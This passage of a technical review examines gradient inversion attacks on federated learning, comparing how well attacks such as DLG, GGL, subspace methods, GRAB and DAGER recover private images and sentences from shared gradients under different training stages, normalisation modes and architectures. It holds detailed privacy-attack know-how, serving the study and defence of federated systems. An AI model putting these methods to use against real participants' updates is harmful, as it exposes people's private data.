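IGSA(X) = K / (‖J(X_1) · ω‖ + … + ‖J(X_K) · ω‖)

An average length of 0.5 gives an IGSA of 2, and an average length of 5 gives an IGSA of 0.2. A high value means that the gradient changes slowly around the private image. For a network with L layers, the weights in ω run from 1 + 1/L to 2. Du and colleagues intend the larger weights for layers near the input, but if the printed list starts at the input, it gives them to the last layers. They normalised the IGSA values separately for each network, so the values can be compared between rounds but not between networks.

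IGSA tracked the reconstruction scores. Reconstructions were acceptable while IGSA was high and tended to fail once it had dropped and was fluctuating at a low level.

This correlation does not establish that smoothness is the cause. A network that produced the same gradient for every image would have an infinite IGSA, yet an attacker could learn nothing about the image from that gradient. IGSA also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes every gradient entry ten times larger and cuts IGSA to a tenth, but does not affect an attack that uses cosine distance.

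IGSA's dependence on scale makes its drop more informative. Gradients usually shrink during training, which alone would raise IGSA. If they shrank here too, they must have become much more sensitive, relative to their size, to small changes in the image. That would help explain why even an attack that ignores the gradient's length becomes less effective.

IGSA describes only the area within a radius of 0.001 around the private image, while random starting noise is more than 60 units away from a 32 by 32 colour photograph. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* therefore evaluates the attack's objective along the whole path from the starting image to the private one.

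### Other tests of the training stage

Guo and colleagues compared an untrained ResNet-18 with a well-trained one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ran the same attack for 24,000 iterations on 64 images from each dataset, and it did worse on the trained network.

They argue that a trained network produces more similar gradients for different images, which makes the images harder for an attacker to tell apart. A separate test on batches of four CIFAR-10 images is consistent with this. PSNR was 22.0 dB when all four images had different labels and 14.0 dB when they all had the same label. In the same-label case, the gradient of one image had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the gradient of the whole batch. However, an attack may also be more likely to mix up images of the same class, regardless of how similar their gradients are.

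Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that recovery is harder when gradients are more similar. They count the private images whose gradients are close to the observed one and treat that count as the number of false solutions the search could reach. The two numbers can differ, because the search can also end at images that are not in any dataset.

*CENSOR* (2025) tested several attacks in a simulation with over a thousand participants and likewise found that most succeed only early in training. The exception was GGL, which searches only among images that a pre-trained GAN can produce and still returned high-quality images in later rounds. But the quality of these images is poor evidence of a leak, because when Guo and colleagues gave GGL random noise instead of the real gradient, it still produced images of the right kind of object as long as it had the label.

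### Why trained ImageNet networks still leaked

Researchers still disagree about how much of this risk carries over to real systems, and *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the privacy of federated learning as actively debated. For trained networks, the disagreement comes from testing much the same attack under different conditions.

| | Geiping and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
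|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 | Nine networks, tested in every round | ResNet-18 |
| Dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet |
| Evidence | Individual pictures | Average PSNR | Average PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS |

**Choice of images.** Most of the ImageNet pictures that Geiping and colleagues show come from the first quarter of the validation set, where ImageNet's ordering puts animals. A fish or a bird is recognisable from its shape and colours. Du and colleagues chose pictures whose private content is in details such as numbers and text, which the attacks lost, so both findings can be true of the same network.

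An attack setting that suits random network weights could make later rounds of training look safer than they are. Geiping and colleagues adjusted the total variation weight to each network, using 0.01 before training and 0.001 after it on the small sigmoid network, and 0 before and 0.01 after on the 20-layer ResNet. They warn that an attack's failure with default settings "is no guarantee for security". Du and colleagues used a weight of 0.00001 in their other tests and do not describe any adjustment between rounds. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though, because Guo and colleagues' attack also got worse on trained networks with the default weight of 0.01 on the CIFAR images.

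In their tests on batches, Du and colleagues count an image as leaked only if its PSNR is above 18 dB and its LPIPS is below 0.1. ImageNet reconstructions can fall well short of this standard before any training. On an untrained ResNet-18, Guo and colleagues measured an average PSNR of 15.8 dB and an average LPIPS of 0.59 for single ImageNet images. A viewer may still recognise the object in an image that fails the test.

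Displaced objects also make PSNR a poor measure of leakage from trained networks. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs have a PSNR of about 9 dB when compared with each other. A sharp reconstruction with the object far from its true position could score almost as low, so an image with a PSNR below 10 dB may still reveal something about the original.

A low average success rate can also hide individual leaks. Du and colleagues' figures show some variation in reconstruction quality within a batch, although they argue that the images usually come out at similar quality. For batches of 20 CIFAR-10 images, 4% of reconstructions passed both thresholds, while the most vulnerable image passed in 47.5% of cases over repeated attacks.

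The PSNR threshold does not fully explain why the results differ, however. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack by Geiping and colleagues averaged 20.1 dB over ten images, which is above the threshold. Du and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset but found that the network resisted attack well in the later rounds.

The 20.1 dB average comes from validation images, which probably produce larger gradients than images the network has trained on. This difference could explain the remaining conflict if Du and colleagues' ten samples were training images, but they do not say which set the samples came from.

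Data augmentation makes objects harder to locate, but it also keeps the network from fitting any one version of an image perfectly, so the gradient stays larger. If a participant augments its data, the attacker can at best recover the altered copy.

Most of these results make sense if leakage depends on how well the network fits the particular image, and the training round is only a rough guide to that fit. A standard ResNet-152 misclassifies about one in five ImageNet validation images, so many of them still produce substantial gradients. This would also explain why reconstruction improved when Geiping and colleagues made a trained network's confident answers wrong. A more direct test would be to attack many images in the same round and compare how well each is reconstructed with the probability the network gives its correct label.

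### Several local steps

Under federated averaging, the server sees only the combined effect of gradients taken at different weights.

In the bias-free two-class model from the discussion of twin data, weights of 1 and −0.5 and pixels of 0.6 and 0.2 give a gradient of (−0.227, −0.076). One step with a learning rate of 1 makes the model more confident, so the next gradient is smaller, at (−0.206, −0.069). If the attacker knows that there were two steps and treats the average of the two gradients as a gradient at the original weights, the closest matching image has pixels of about 0.56 and 0.19, which is 6% too dark. After ten steps, it is 37% too dark. Only the brightness is wrong in this model, but in a deep network the direction of the gradient changes as well.

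Du and colleagues derive a similar result for fully connected networks with two classes. The reconstruction error depends on the sum of all the gradients after the first, so it builds up with each step. They also tested an untrained ResNet-18, using a different batch of four CIFAR-10 images for each step. Average LPIPS rose from 0.017 after one step to 0.109 after three and 0.145 after ten. Knowing the batch size hardly helped the attacker, as LPIPS was still 0.143 after ten steps.

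An attacker who knows the participant's settings can simulate all the local steps on the dummy images and compare the resulting update with the real one. If the dummy images are identical to the private images and are processed in the same order, the two updates match exactly, so the derivation no longer applies. Guo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. The table shows PSNR in decibels.

| Passes through the data | Batch size | Simulation, correct settings | Simulation, wrong settings | No simulation |
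|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 11.0 |

Without simulation, the attack did no better than a blank picture, which scores about 11.5 dB. With the correct settings, it gained around 3 dB for batches of 8 and 16, but still scored far below the 21.4 dB that the same attack reached on the gradient of a single image. Smaller batches mean more steps for the same data, and a batch size of 1 gave the lowest scores in the simulations with correct settings. But going from one pass over the data to five made little difference, so the number of steps alone does not determine the result.

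Local steps should protect participants mainly early in training, and the network's own progress should protect them later. Early on, gradients are large and each step moves the weights a long way, so a participant's update is a poor substitute for the first gradient. Late in training, the weights barely move and the update is closer to a multiple of one gradient, but by then the network fits most images well, and even a single gradient is hard to invert. Geiping and colleagues succeeded with 100 local steps, but they used an untrained network and a very low learning rate, so their experiment tested neither protection.

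### Exposure in the early rounds

A participant's privacy depends on the most revealing update it sends. The server can store every update and attack the earliest ones later, including with methods that do not exist yet. If it recovers a photograph from round 3, the person in the photograph is exposed even if the network resists the attack by round 80.

Many participants will take part in early rounds. In another test, Du and colleagues had the server pick a random 10% of participants each round, which gives each participant a 79% chance of taking part at least once in the first 15 rounds. *CENSOR* raises particular concern about participants who join at the start with only one or a few examples. Their updates mix few images, and if they also take only one local step, the server receives almost exactly the gradient that DLG-style attacks need.

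Du and colleagues suggest concentrating defences on the vulnerable phases of training. For example, participants could add noise to their updates only in the early rounds, or the system could start from a network trained on public data. Neither measure protects every image. If the classes change, a pre-trained network usually needs a new, random last layer, which makes the output errors large again. An unusual photograph that the network still misclassifies in round 80 may also have a large gradient.

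## Current vision models and object detectors: the 2025 and 2026 tests

Most of the experiments so far used ResNets, VGGs or smaller networks. Viktor Valadi and colleagues attacked newer image classifiers and object detectors in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (posted in 2025, revised in 2026). Most of the attacks failed, even under conditions that favoured the attacker. They also devised a test to find out why an attack fails, and its results suggest that normalisation layers are one cause but not the only one.

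### The attacker's advantages

Valadi and colleagues assumed an honest-but-curious server and used the same kind of attack as Geiping and colleagues, with cosine distance and a total variation penalty. The participant sent the gradient of a single image. The attacker knew the label, and the participant's network ran without dropout. Neither condition helps the attacker much, because an attacker can usually read the label from the gradient of one image, and earlier research had worked out which features dropout removed for batches of fewer than four images.

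For the ImageNet tests, they also chose an image that leaked easily. They drew five at random, attacked them through Swin-T, the network that had leaked most in preliminary trials, and kept the one with the best reconstruction. They then attacked that image 30 times on each network, starting from different noise each time. An automatic search tuned the learning rate between 0.0001 and 100 and the total variation weight between 0.000001 and 0.1.

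The search chose its settings mainly by SSIM, which requires the original image. A real attacker doesn't have that image and could not tune an attack this well, so Geiping and colleagues' warning about default settings hardly applies here.

A single image per setting can't show how often a network leaks, because results for the same network can vary widely between images, as they did in Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet tests. The selection also biases the comparison towards Swin-T, because one of the four rejected images might have leaked more from another network.

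### Five classifiers trained on ImageNet

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and every patch exchanges information with every other. Swin-T and its successor SwinV2-T use patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which exchange information within small windows. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and MaxViT-T combines convolutions with the exchange of information between patches. All five models took images of 224 by 224 pixels.

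| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Some recognisable structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Faint overall colours, no objects |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Faint overall colours, no objects |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

Only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, and adding a second image to the batch turned its reconstructions almost entirely into noise. The effect of batch size matters more in practice than the differences between the networks, because participants rarely train on one image at a time.

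Valadi and colleagues separated leaks from failures partly by looking at the reconstructions, because an image with the right overall colours can get a moderate SSIM without revealing any content. They count Swin-T as a leak and ConvNeXt-T as a failure, although Swin-T scored only 0.044 higher.

They suggest that ViT-B/16 resists partly because its large patches mix spatial detail early. The size of the first layer does not support a simple version of this explanation. The layer turns each 16 by 16 colour patch, which has 768 values, into 768 numbers, so it need not lose any information. Swin-T, SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T all turn patches of 48 values into 96 numbers, but only one of the three leaked recognisable structure, so the difference must arise later in the network.

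Valadi and colleagues also adapted the five networks to CIFAR-10's small images. In ConvNeXt-T, for example, they changed the first convolution from 4 by 4 kernels with a stride of 4 to 3 by 3 kernels with a stride of 1. This raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 tests described earlier used these adapted networks, and only Swin-T and SwinV2-T leaked when the attack started from noise.

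ConvNeXt-T's resistance is surprising because a smaller stride gives the attacker more equations. Valadi and colleagues argue that some earlier attacks on modern networks worked because researchers had applied architectures designed for 224 by 224 images directly to much smaller images, or had changed ViT-B/16's standard configuration.

### Normalisation from the current input

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep features in a convenient range by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, the layer computes both from the current batch. If the batch is a single image, it computes them for each channel from all the positions in that image. In inference mode, the layer uses fixed values stored during earlier training.

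The table shows three inputs to a layer with one channel and three positions. The stored mean is 2 and the stored standard deviation is 1.

| Inputs | Training mode | Inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 2, 6 | −0.93, −0.46, 1.39 | −1, 0, 4 |
| 10, 20, 30 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 8, 18, 28 |

The first two rows differ only in the last input. In inference mode, only the last output changes, but in training mode all three change because the new value shifts the mean and the standard deviation. An attacker who corrects one part of the dummy image therefore disturbs the features everywhere else, including places that were already right. This makes it harder to identify the wrong pixels during optimisation.

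The values in the last row are ten times those in the first, but in training mode the outputs are identical. The layer discards each channel's overall level and contrast, so later layers cannot pass that information into the gradient. The division method also fails in training mode at the layer before the normalisation. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to a whole channel, so the gradient of that layer's bias is zero.

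Inference mode avoids all of this, and Valadi and colleagues write that most earlier research on these attacks used it. Participants normally compute their gradients in training mode, so results from inference mode can overstate the risk.

An attacker can sometimes recover the statistics of the private batch. During training, the layer updates its stored mean as

new stored mean = (1 − m) · old stored mean + m · batch mean

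where m is a known constant, often 0.1. If the stored mean goes from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch mean was (2.3 − 1.8) / 0.1 = 5. Participants who send their stored statistics to the server along with the weights therefore reveal the batch statistics exactly. The attacker can then penalise dummy images whose statistics differ. When participants keep the stored statistics to themselves, Valadi and colleagues have the attacker search other images for statistics that fit the observed gradient.

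ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt networks use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation always computes its statistics from the current input, so an attacker can't hope to find these networks in a mode where those statistics are fixed. However, in these designs it works on each patch or position separately, so it does not tie distant parts of the image together as batch normalisation does.

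### ResNet-18 with two kinds of block

A standard ResNet-18 has post-activation blocks, in which normalisation follows each convolution. The pre-activation version has the same depth and width but puts normalisation and the activation function before each convolution.

Valadi and colleagues recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation version even in training mode. The post-activation version resisted the attack in training mode but leaked content in inference mode, which may help explain why earlier attacks on ordinary ResNets succeeded.

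The tests do not establish why the order matters. One possible reason is that a post-activation network normalises every convolution's output before anything else uses it. In a pre-activation network, most skip connections carry features past the normalisation layers unchanged, so more information about level and contrast can reach later layers.

With shared statistics, the attack on the pre-activation network produced a poor reconstruction, with an SSIM of 0.054, compared with 0.030 for Huang and colleagues' public attack code. Valadi and colleagues count this leak as a success, although ConvNeXt-T's failed ImageNet reconstruction had scored 0.343. Scores for different images are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large shows how much the verdicts depend on what a viewer could recognise.

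### Walking from noise to the private image

When an attack fails, its optimiser may have been poor, or the objective may never have pointed towards the private image. Valadi and colleagues built a probe to tell these cases apart. It requires the private image, so it is a diagnostic tool and not an attack. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random noise x₀ and connect it to the private image x\* by a straight line, x(α) = (1 − α) · x₀ + α · x\*. At α = 0 the point is pure noise, and at α = 1 it is the private image.
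2. Compute the attack's objective at 141 points along the line, from α = −0.2 to α = 1.2.
3. At every fifth point, take a small step towards the private image and record how much the objective falls.
4. From the same point, take ten steps of the same size in random directions. Each direction is smooth noise, made at a quarter of the image's resolution and then enlarged.
5. Record whether the step towards the private image lowered the objective more than all ten random steps did.
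6. Repeat this for ten different noise images, using the same random directions for every network.

The table shows how often the step towards the private image failed to beat the random steps on two object detectors.

| Detector | Normalisation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | Training mode | 0.97 |
| YOLOv8-nano | Inference mode | 0.00 |
| DETR | Fixed | 0.91 |

If the direction of the private image were no better than a random one, it would fail to come first among the eleven steps ten times in eleven, a rate of 0.91. DETR's failure rate matches this chance level. YOLOv8-nano's rate in training mode is slightly worse than chance, perhaps because the random steps are smooth, while the step towards the private image also removes noise.

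A low failure rate does not guarantee a successful attack, because a step can beat ten random steps and still lower the objective far less than the best step could. For 32 by 32 images, the best of ten random steps typically lowers the objective about 11% as much as the best smooth step of the same size could. For 224 by 224 images, it lowers it only about 1.6% as much, because there are many more possible directions.

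At 224 by 224 pixels, the probe did not distinguish networks that leaked from those that did not, so it cannot explain the failures on ImageNet. A high failure rate also does not prove that there is no route to the private image, because an optimiser can follow a curved path there even when the straight one does not help.

### Object detectors

An object detector predicts a class and a surrounding box for every object in a picture. Valadi and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a standard dataset for this task, and gave the attacker the correct boxes for each image.

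The clearest evidence that normalisation matters comes from YOLOv8-nano, whose failure rate fell from 0.97 to 0.00 when only the normalisation mode changed. Normalisation does not explain everything, because DETR's failure rate was at chance level even though its batch-normalisation layers use fixed statistics. DETR pairs its predictions with the real objects before it computes the loss, and the pairing can change suddenly as the image changes. This may be one reason the objective gives the reconstruction so little direction.

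In an earlier version of their study, Valadi and colleagues found that the unmodified YOLOv8-nano detector resisted image reconstruction even in inference mode. They then replaced its blocks with simpler ones from ResNet. A version with pre-activation blocks still resisted reconstruction in training mode, and recognisable images appeared only when they combined simple ResNet blocks with inference mode. They concluded that the original architecture was inherently robust.

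The probe's rate of 0.00 makes that conclusion less convincing for inference mode, since the objective pointed towards the private image. Rounding probably contributed to the failure. The objective on this detector varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between noise and the private image. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a cosine calculated in single precision cannot capture such a small change.

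The gradient may still contain the difference. A cosine distance of 10⁻¹⁰ means that two gradients, scaled to length 1, differ by about 0.0014%. Single precision can store a difference of that size in the gradient entries, and the difference is lost only when the attacker computes a single cosine from the two gradients.

Valadi and colleagues tested YOLOv8-nano with untrained weights. Untrained networks are usually the easiest to attack, so the model's resistance in training mode is more impressive. But the clear direction in inference mode may disappear once the model is trained.

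Their argument that fixed normalisation is unrealistic also applies less well to detectors, because DETR and the version of RetinaNet they used both keep batch statistics fixed during training. They had to replace RetinaNet's normalisation layers to test it in training mode.

### No direction, or too many solutions

Valadi and colleagues distinguish two ways an attack can fail. In one, the objective gives the optimiser no direction towards the private image from most points along the path. This happened with YOLOv8-nano in training mode and DETR, and with MaxViT-T on CIFAR-10 for most of the path. More iterations or restarts are unlikely to help, because the optimiser would still have almost nothing to guide it. An attacker would have to change the objective, for instance by first recovering the batch statistics.

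On other networks, such as ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T on CIFAR-10, there is a direction, but many different images match the gradient almost equally well. The probe usually found a direction on these two networks, but the attack still needed a starting image with at least 40% of the pixels already correct. On ViT-B/16, the attack sometimes lowered the objective while making the image look less like the original.

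Additional knowledge about images could help an attacker choose among solutions that fit the gradient almost equally well. Valadi and colleagues doubt that it helps much unless the gradient already contains usable information. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (November 2026) gives some support to this view. It tested an attack on ViT-Small, a vision transformer that participants adapted with LoRA, which freezes a network's original weights and trains small added matrices instead. Many images produced nearly the same gradient, including copies with their patches in the wrong places.

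On single CIFAR-10 images, an attack with a learned image model averaged 15.8 dB, and one without it averaged 15.0 dB. The image model helped far more when the server had built extra trainable position embeddings into the network, which put more information about position into the gradient. The attack then reached 25.9 dB with the image model and 16.6 dB without it. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* treats this server as honest-but-curious because the server announces the architecture in advance, but under Geiping and colleagues' definition, an honest-but-curious server cannot change the architecture to suit the attack.

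Guo and colleagues also found that gradient matching requires little of the attacker but gives unsatisfactory results under ordinary training conditions. When participants trained only a small set of weights, as with LoRA, attacks worked fairly well on small images but poorly on ImageNet.

They offer a theorem to explain the effect of resolution. It sets a limit on the distance between the reconstruction and the private image, and this limit grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so it is seven times higher at 224 by 224 than at 32 by 32. But the distance combines the errors of all the pixel values. If every value is wrong by 0.1, the distance is 5.5 for the small image and 38.8 for the large one, also a factor of seven, so the theorem allows the same error per pixel at both sizes. It also assumes a bowl-shaped objective with a single minimum, which false minima and twin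 data rule out.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that detailed image reconstruction is not a critical risk in production systems with modern vision networks and an honest-but-curious server. Their results support this for gradient matching with cosine distance, but they did not test attacks that solve equations layer by layer, such as R-GAP and R-CONV, which do not need the objective to provide a search direction. An earlier version of the paper went further, calling the consistent failures "empirical proofs of infeasibility". The probe's results for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T are evidence against that claim.

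### The Swedish hospital pilot

Valadi and colleagues were partly responding to a case in Sweden. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In autumn 2022, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised them on the law. Valadi and colleagues write that IMY considered gradient inversion a possible route to patient data and that, as a result, the project was not extended.

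IMY's documents describe attacks that use the trained shared model and don't require a participant's gradient. The *English Summary* names membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which tries to recreate records from a finished model. It describes obtaining the other hospital's data by such methods as "possible, albeit cumbersome".

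IMY's full account, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a case very different from the image experiments. The data were table entries such as sex, age and length of stay. Each hospital would train for an agreed number of passes over its data before sending the model's weights to a central server. The project used no real patient data, so IMY was assessing a plan. The hospitals estimated that an attack would take a specialist a couple of weeks and might not succeed.

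IMY's description of model inversion also overstates the attack. The attacker invents a patient, enters the details into the model and adjusts them until the predicted risk of readmission is close to 100%. IMY says that the resulting record was probably in the training data. But a high prediction shows only that the model assigns such a patient a high risk, and many imaginary patients could produce it.

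However, two participating hospitals have little protection from each other. If the server takes a plain average of their weights, each can calculate the other's weights exactly. For example, if one hospital sent 0.4 for a weight and received an average of 0.5, the other must have sent 0.6. Either could then try gradient inversion on the other's update, although the many local steps would make this difficult. The tests by Valadi and colleagues don't show how difficult, because they cover only images.

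IMY concluded that combining the models would amount to disclosing personal data between the hospitals. Patient data are generally confidential under Swedish law, and IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. It limited its conclusion to this project and said other forms of federated learning might be different.

Valadi and colleagues present the case as useful work that stopped because the risk was poorly understood. They also have an interest in the question, since four of the six work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, and another works at AI Sweden, which supported the hospitals' project.

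## Other methods that recover data from trained networks

A trained network's gradient may still be unsafe to share even if DLG fails to recover data from it. DLG only tries to match the gradient, and uses no knowledge of the layers' structure or of what private data look like. Attacks that use such knowledge have recovered batches of images and exact sentences from trained networks, although each depends on conditions that many systems do not meet.

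### Fully connected layers: searching a small subspace

When a batch contains several examples, dividing the weight gradients of one unit in a fully connected layer by that unit's bias gradient gives a blend of the inputs. Each unit gives a different blend, and together the blends narrow down the possible inputs.

Suppose a batch contains the two-pixel images (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), and they contribute −0.3 and −0.1 to one unit's output error. The unit's weight gradients are −0.12 and −0.28 and its bias gradient is −0.4, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the blend (0.3, 0.7). A second unit with contributions of 0.3 and −0.1 gives the blend (0, 1). The pixels add up to 1 in both blends and in both private images, so the private images must lie somewhere on the line through the two blends, which the attacker can draw.

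*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (November 2026) uses this fact to narrow the search. An affine subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. Earlier attacks used a linear subspace, which must pass through the origin and usually has one more dimension. In the two-pixel example, the linear subspace is the whole plane, so it rules nothing out. A batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images has 49,152 pixel values, but inside the affine subspace 15 numbers specify each image, or 240 for the batch.

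Training changes the output errors, and therefore the proportions of each blend, but every blend still lies in the subspace that contains the inputs. If all the errors shrink by a factor of 900, the weight and bias gradients shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, the attacker needs at least as many active units in the layer as there are images in the batch.

The attack keeps Geiping and colleagues' cosine distance and total variation penalty. Its soft version adds a penalty for moving away from the subspace, while its hard version allows no movement outside it. Both versions also use the subspaces of later fully connected layers.

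The tests used a network with three fully connected layers, trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 or on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. The attacker knew the batch size but not the labels. One of the baselines, the Cocktail Party Attack, separates the blends into individual images, as software can separate voices recorded in a crowded room. The table shows LPIPS averaged over five batches, and a lower value means a closer copy.

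| Training data and activation | Batch size | Geiping and colleagues | Cocktail Party | Soft affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 16 | 0.206 | 0.162 | 0.161 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 128 | 0.565 | 0.517 | 0.474 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, leaky ReLU | 16 | 0.115 | 0.156 | 0.054 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, leaky ReLU | 128 | 0.406 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | 128 | 0.726 | 0.275 | 0.664 |

With leaky ReLU on Tiny-ImageNet, the average for a batch of 128 images was below Du and colleagues' failure threshold of 0.1. With ReLU, the same attack did much worse than the Cocktail Party Attack. At most ten units in the second layer were active, too few to determine that layer's subspace.

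The soft affine attack sometimes returned the same image twice and missed another. This happened less when the attacker assumed the batch was larger than it was. For 16 CIFAR-10 images and a ReLU network, the LPIPS distance fell from 0.161 to 0.034 when the attacker assumed 32 images and the experimenters scored only the best 16 results. Assuming only 12 images raised the distance to 0.236.

These results show that the images could still be recovered after 20 epochs of training, but they are weaker evidence about networks that fit their data closely. A plain fully connected network classifies photographs poorly, so many images probably still produced large errors.

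The second test used VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Its fully connected layers come at the end, so the attack recovers the features that enter the first of these layers. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the recovered and true features, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Batch size | Cocktail Party | Hard linear, labels unknown | Hard linear, labels known |
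|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| 64 | 0.922 | 0.791 | 0.991 |
| 256 | 0.919 | 0.614 | 0.957 |

Without the labels, the Cocktail Party Attack beat all the new variants except at a batch size of 16, where the hard affine version scored 0.964. With the labels, the hard linear attack recovered the features almost perfectly. An attacker can therefore recover the internal features of a large batch from the gradient of a fully trained classifier.

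The attacker still has to turn those features into pictures. VGG-16 makes this easier because it passes 25,088 features to its first fully connected layer, with separate values for different parts of the image. Most newer classifiers average each channel over the whole image first, which discards much of the information about position.

### Learned image models: gradient or guesswork?

An attacker can also restrict the search to realistic images by using a generator, a network trained on public photographs to turn a short code into an image. The attack adjusts the code, rather than the pixels, until the generated image produces a gradient close to the observed one. It then adjusts the generator's weights to improve the match.

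*Breaking the Privacy Promise* used this method to attack ViT-Small with LoRA. At the LoRA size used in most of the tests, a participant sends about 3.5 million gradient entries, compared with 21 million when it trains the whole network.

The generator helped far more when the server added trainable position embeddings to the network. The table shows average PSNR for single images with and without these embeddings.

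| Private images | Generator's training data | Generator only | Generator and added embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 13.9 dB | 24.2 dB |
| Stanford Cars, 64 by 64 | LSUN Cars | 9.0 dB | 20.8 dB |
| CelebA faces, 128 by 128 | CelebA-HQ | 11.7 dB | 19.5 dB |

Both columns in each row use the same generator, so the gain of 8 to 12 dB comes from the extra information in the gradient. The generator also worked on kinds of images it had not been trained on. A generator trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes reached 24.2 dB on CIFAR-100, close to the 25.9 dB it reached on CIFAR-10. The result for faces is harder to interpret, because CelebA-HQ is a selection from CelebA and the generator may have been trained on other photographs of the same people.

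Adding noise to the gradient is another way to separate the two sources. With the added embeddings, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the average SSIM on CIFAR-10 from 0.79 to 0.03, even though the generator kept everything it had learned about images. A generator can therefore make the result look realistic, but it cannot supply the details of a particular photograph.

Some of the test conditions also favoured the attacker. LoRA normally starts one of its two added matrices at zero, which makes the first gradient of the other zero. The main tests started both at random values. With the usual start, PSNR fell from 25.9 to 23.5 dB with the added embeddings and from 15.8 to 13.5 dB without them. Batch size had a larger effect. Even with the added embeddings, the attack averaged 21.0 dB for batches of 4 but only 11.8 dB for batches of 32, about the score of a blank picture.

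The dataset used for earlier training also made a large difference. The 25.9 dB result came from a network trained on ImageNet, while the same attack reached 17.7 dB on a network trained on CIFAR images. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* attributes the difference to the richer features learned from ImageNet. Another possible reason is that the CIFAR-trained network already fitted images like the private ones, so its output errors were smaller. In a separate test, SSIM fell over 100 rounds of federated training while LPIPS stayed about the same.

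### DLG and its successors on trained language models

In 2019, DLG recovered three complete sentences from a BERT model with random weights. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, tested DLG on BERT models with published, trained weights. They froze the word embeddings and left dropout on, as a real participant might.

The GRAB attack alternates between two searches. The first adjusts dummy embeddings together with a guess about which features dropout switched off. The second rearranges the recovered words and keeps the orders whose gradients are closest to the observed gradients. The table shows results for single sentences of about five to nine words on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. LAMP is an earlier attack that uses a second language model to favour fluent text. The scores measure overlap with the original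 text, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Attack | Single words | Pairs of adjacent words | Longest sequence in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 51.4 | 7.5 | 33.1 |
| LAMP | 76.4 | 34.3 | 60.2 |
| GRAB without the dropout guess | 64.6 | 29.3 | 52.5 |
| GRAB | 84.8 | 50.2 | 69.3 |

DLG found about half the words but rarely put them in the right order. In one example from a smaller BERT, the private sentence was "mary is shorter than five feet". DLG returned "broken.meries youth area finals", while GRAB recovered the whole sentence.

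The 2019 test differed in its task as well as in training, and it did not involve frozen embeddings. Guessing the dropout pattern raised GRAB's single-word score by 20 points, so dropout probably explains part of DLG's poor result too. The comparison does show that the gradients contained much more of the text than DLG recovered.

The attacker knew the labels and sentence lengths in this comparison, but GRAB worked nearly as well without them. For batches of 32 on BERT-base, a 12-layer version of BERT, GRAB's single-word score was 54.9 with this knowledge and 53.8 without it.

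### Checking tokens against the gradient

The subspace method is even more useful for text, because a language model can receive only the tokens (words or word fragments) in its vocabulary, and an attacker can test every one. DAGER, an attack from 2024, does this with the gradient of a transformer's attention layers. For example, if the embeddings of all the private tokens have a zero as their third entry, so does every vector in their subspace, and the attacker can rule out any token whose embedding has a nonzero third entry.

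DAGER first finds the tokens that fit the subspace in the first layer, then uses the next layer to work out their order. In a decoder, the type of model that predicts the next token, each position depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can reconstruct a sentence one token at a time. The subspace test works only if the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has entries. Otherwise the subspace can fill the whole space, in which case every token fits.

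*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced this pass-or-fail test with a gradual search. The attack moves dummy embeddings towards the subspaces of the first 15 layers, then picks the nearest token in the vocabulary. It makes 500 attempts from different starting points drawn from typical embeddings in public text. The attacker must know the batch size and the length of each sequence, but not the labels.

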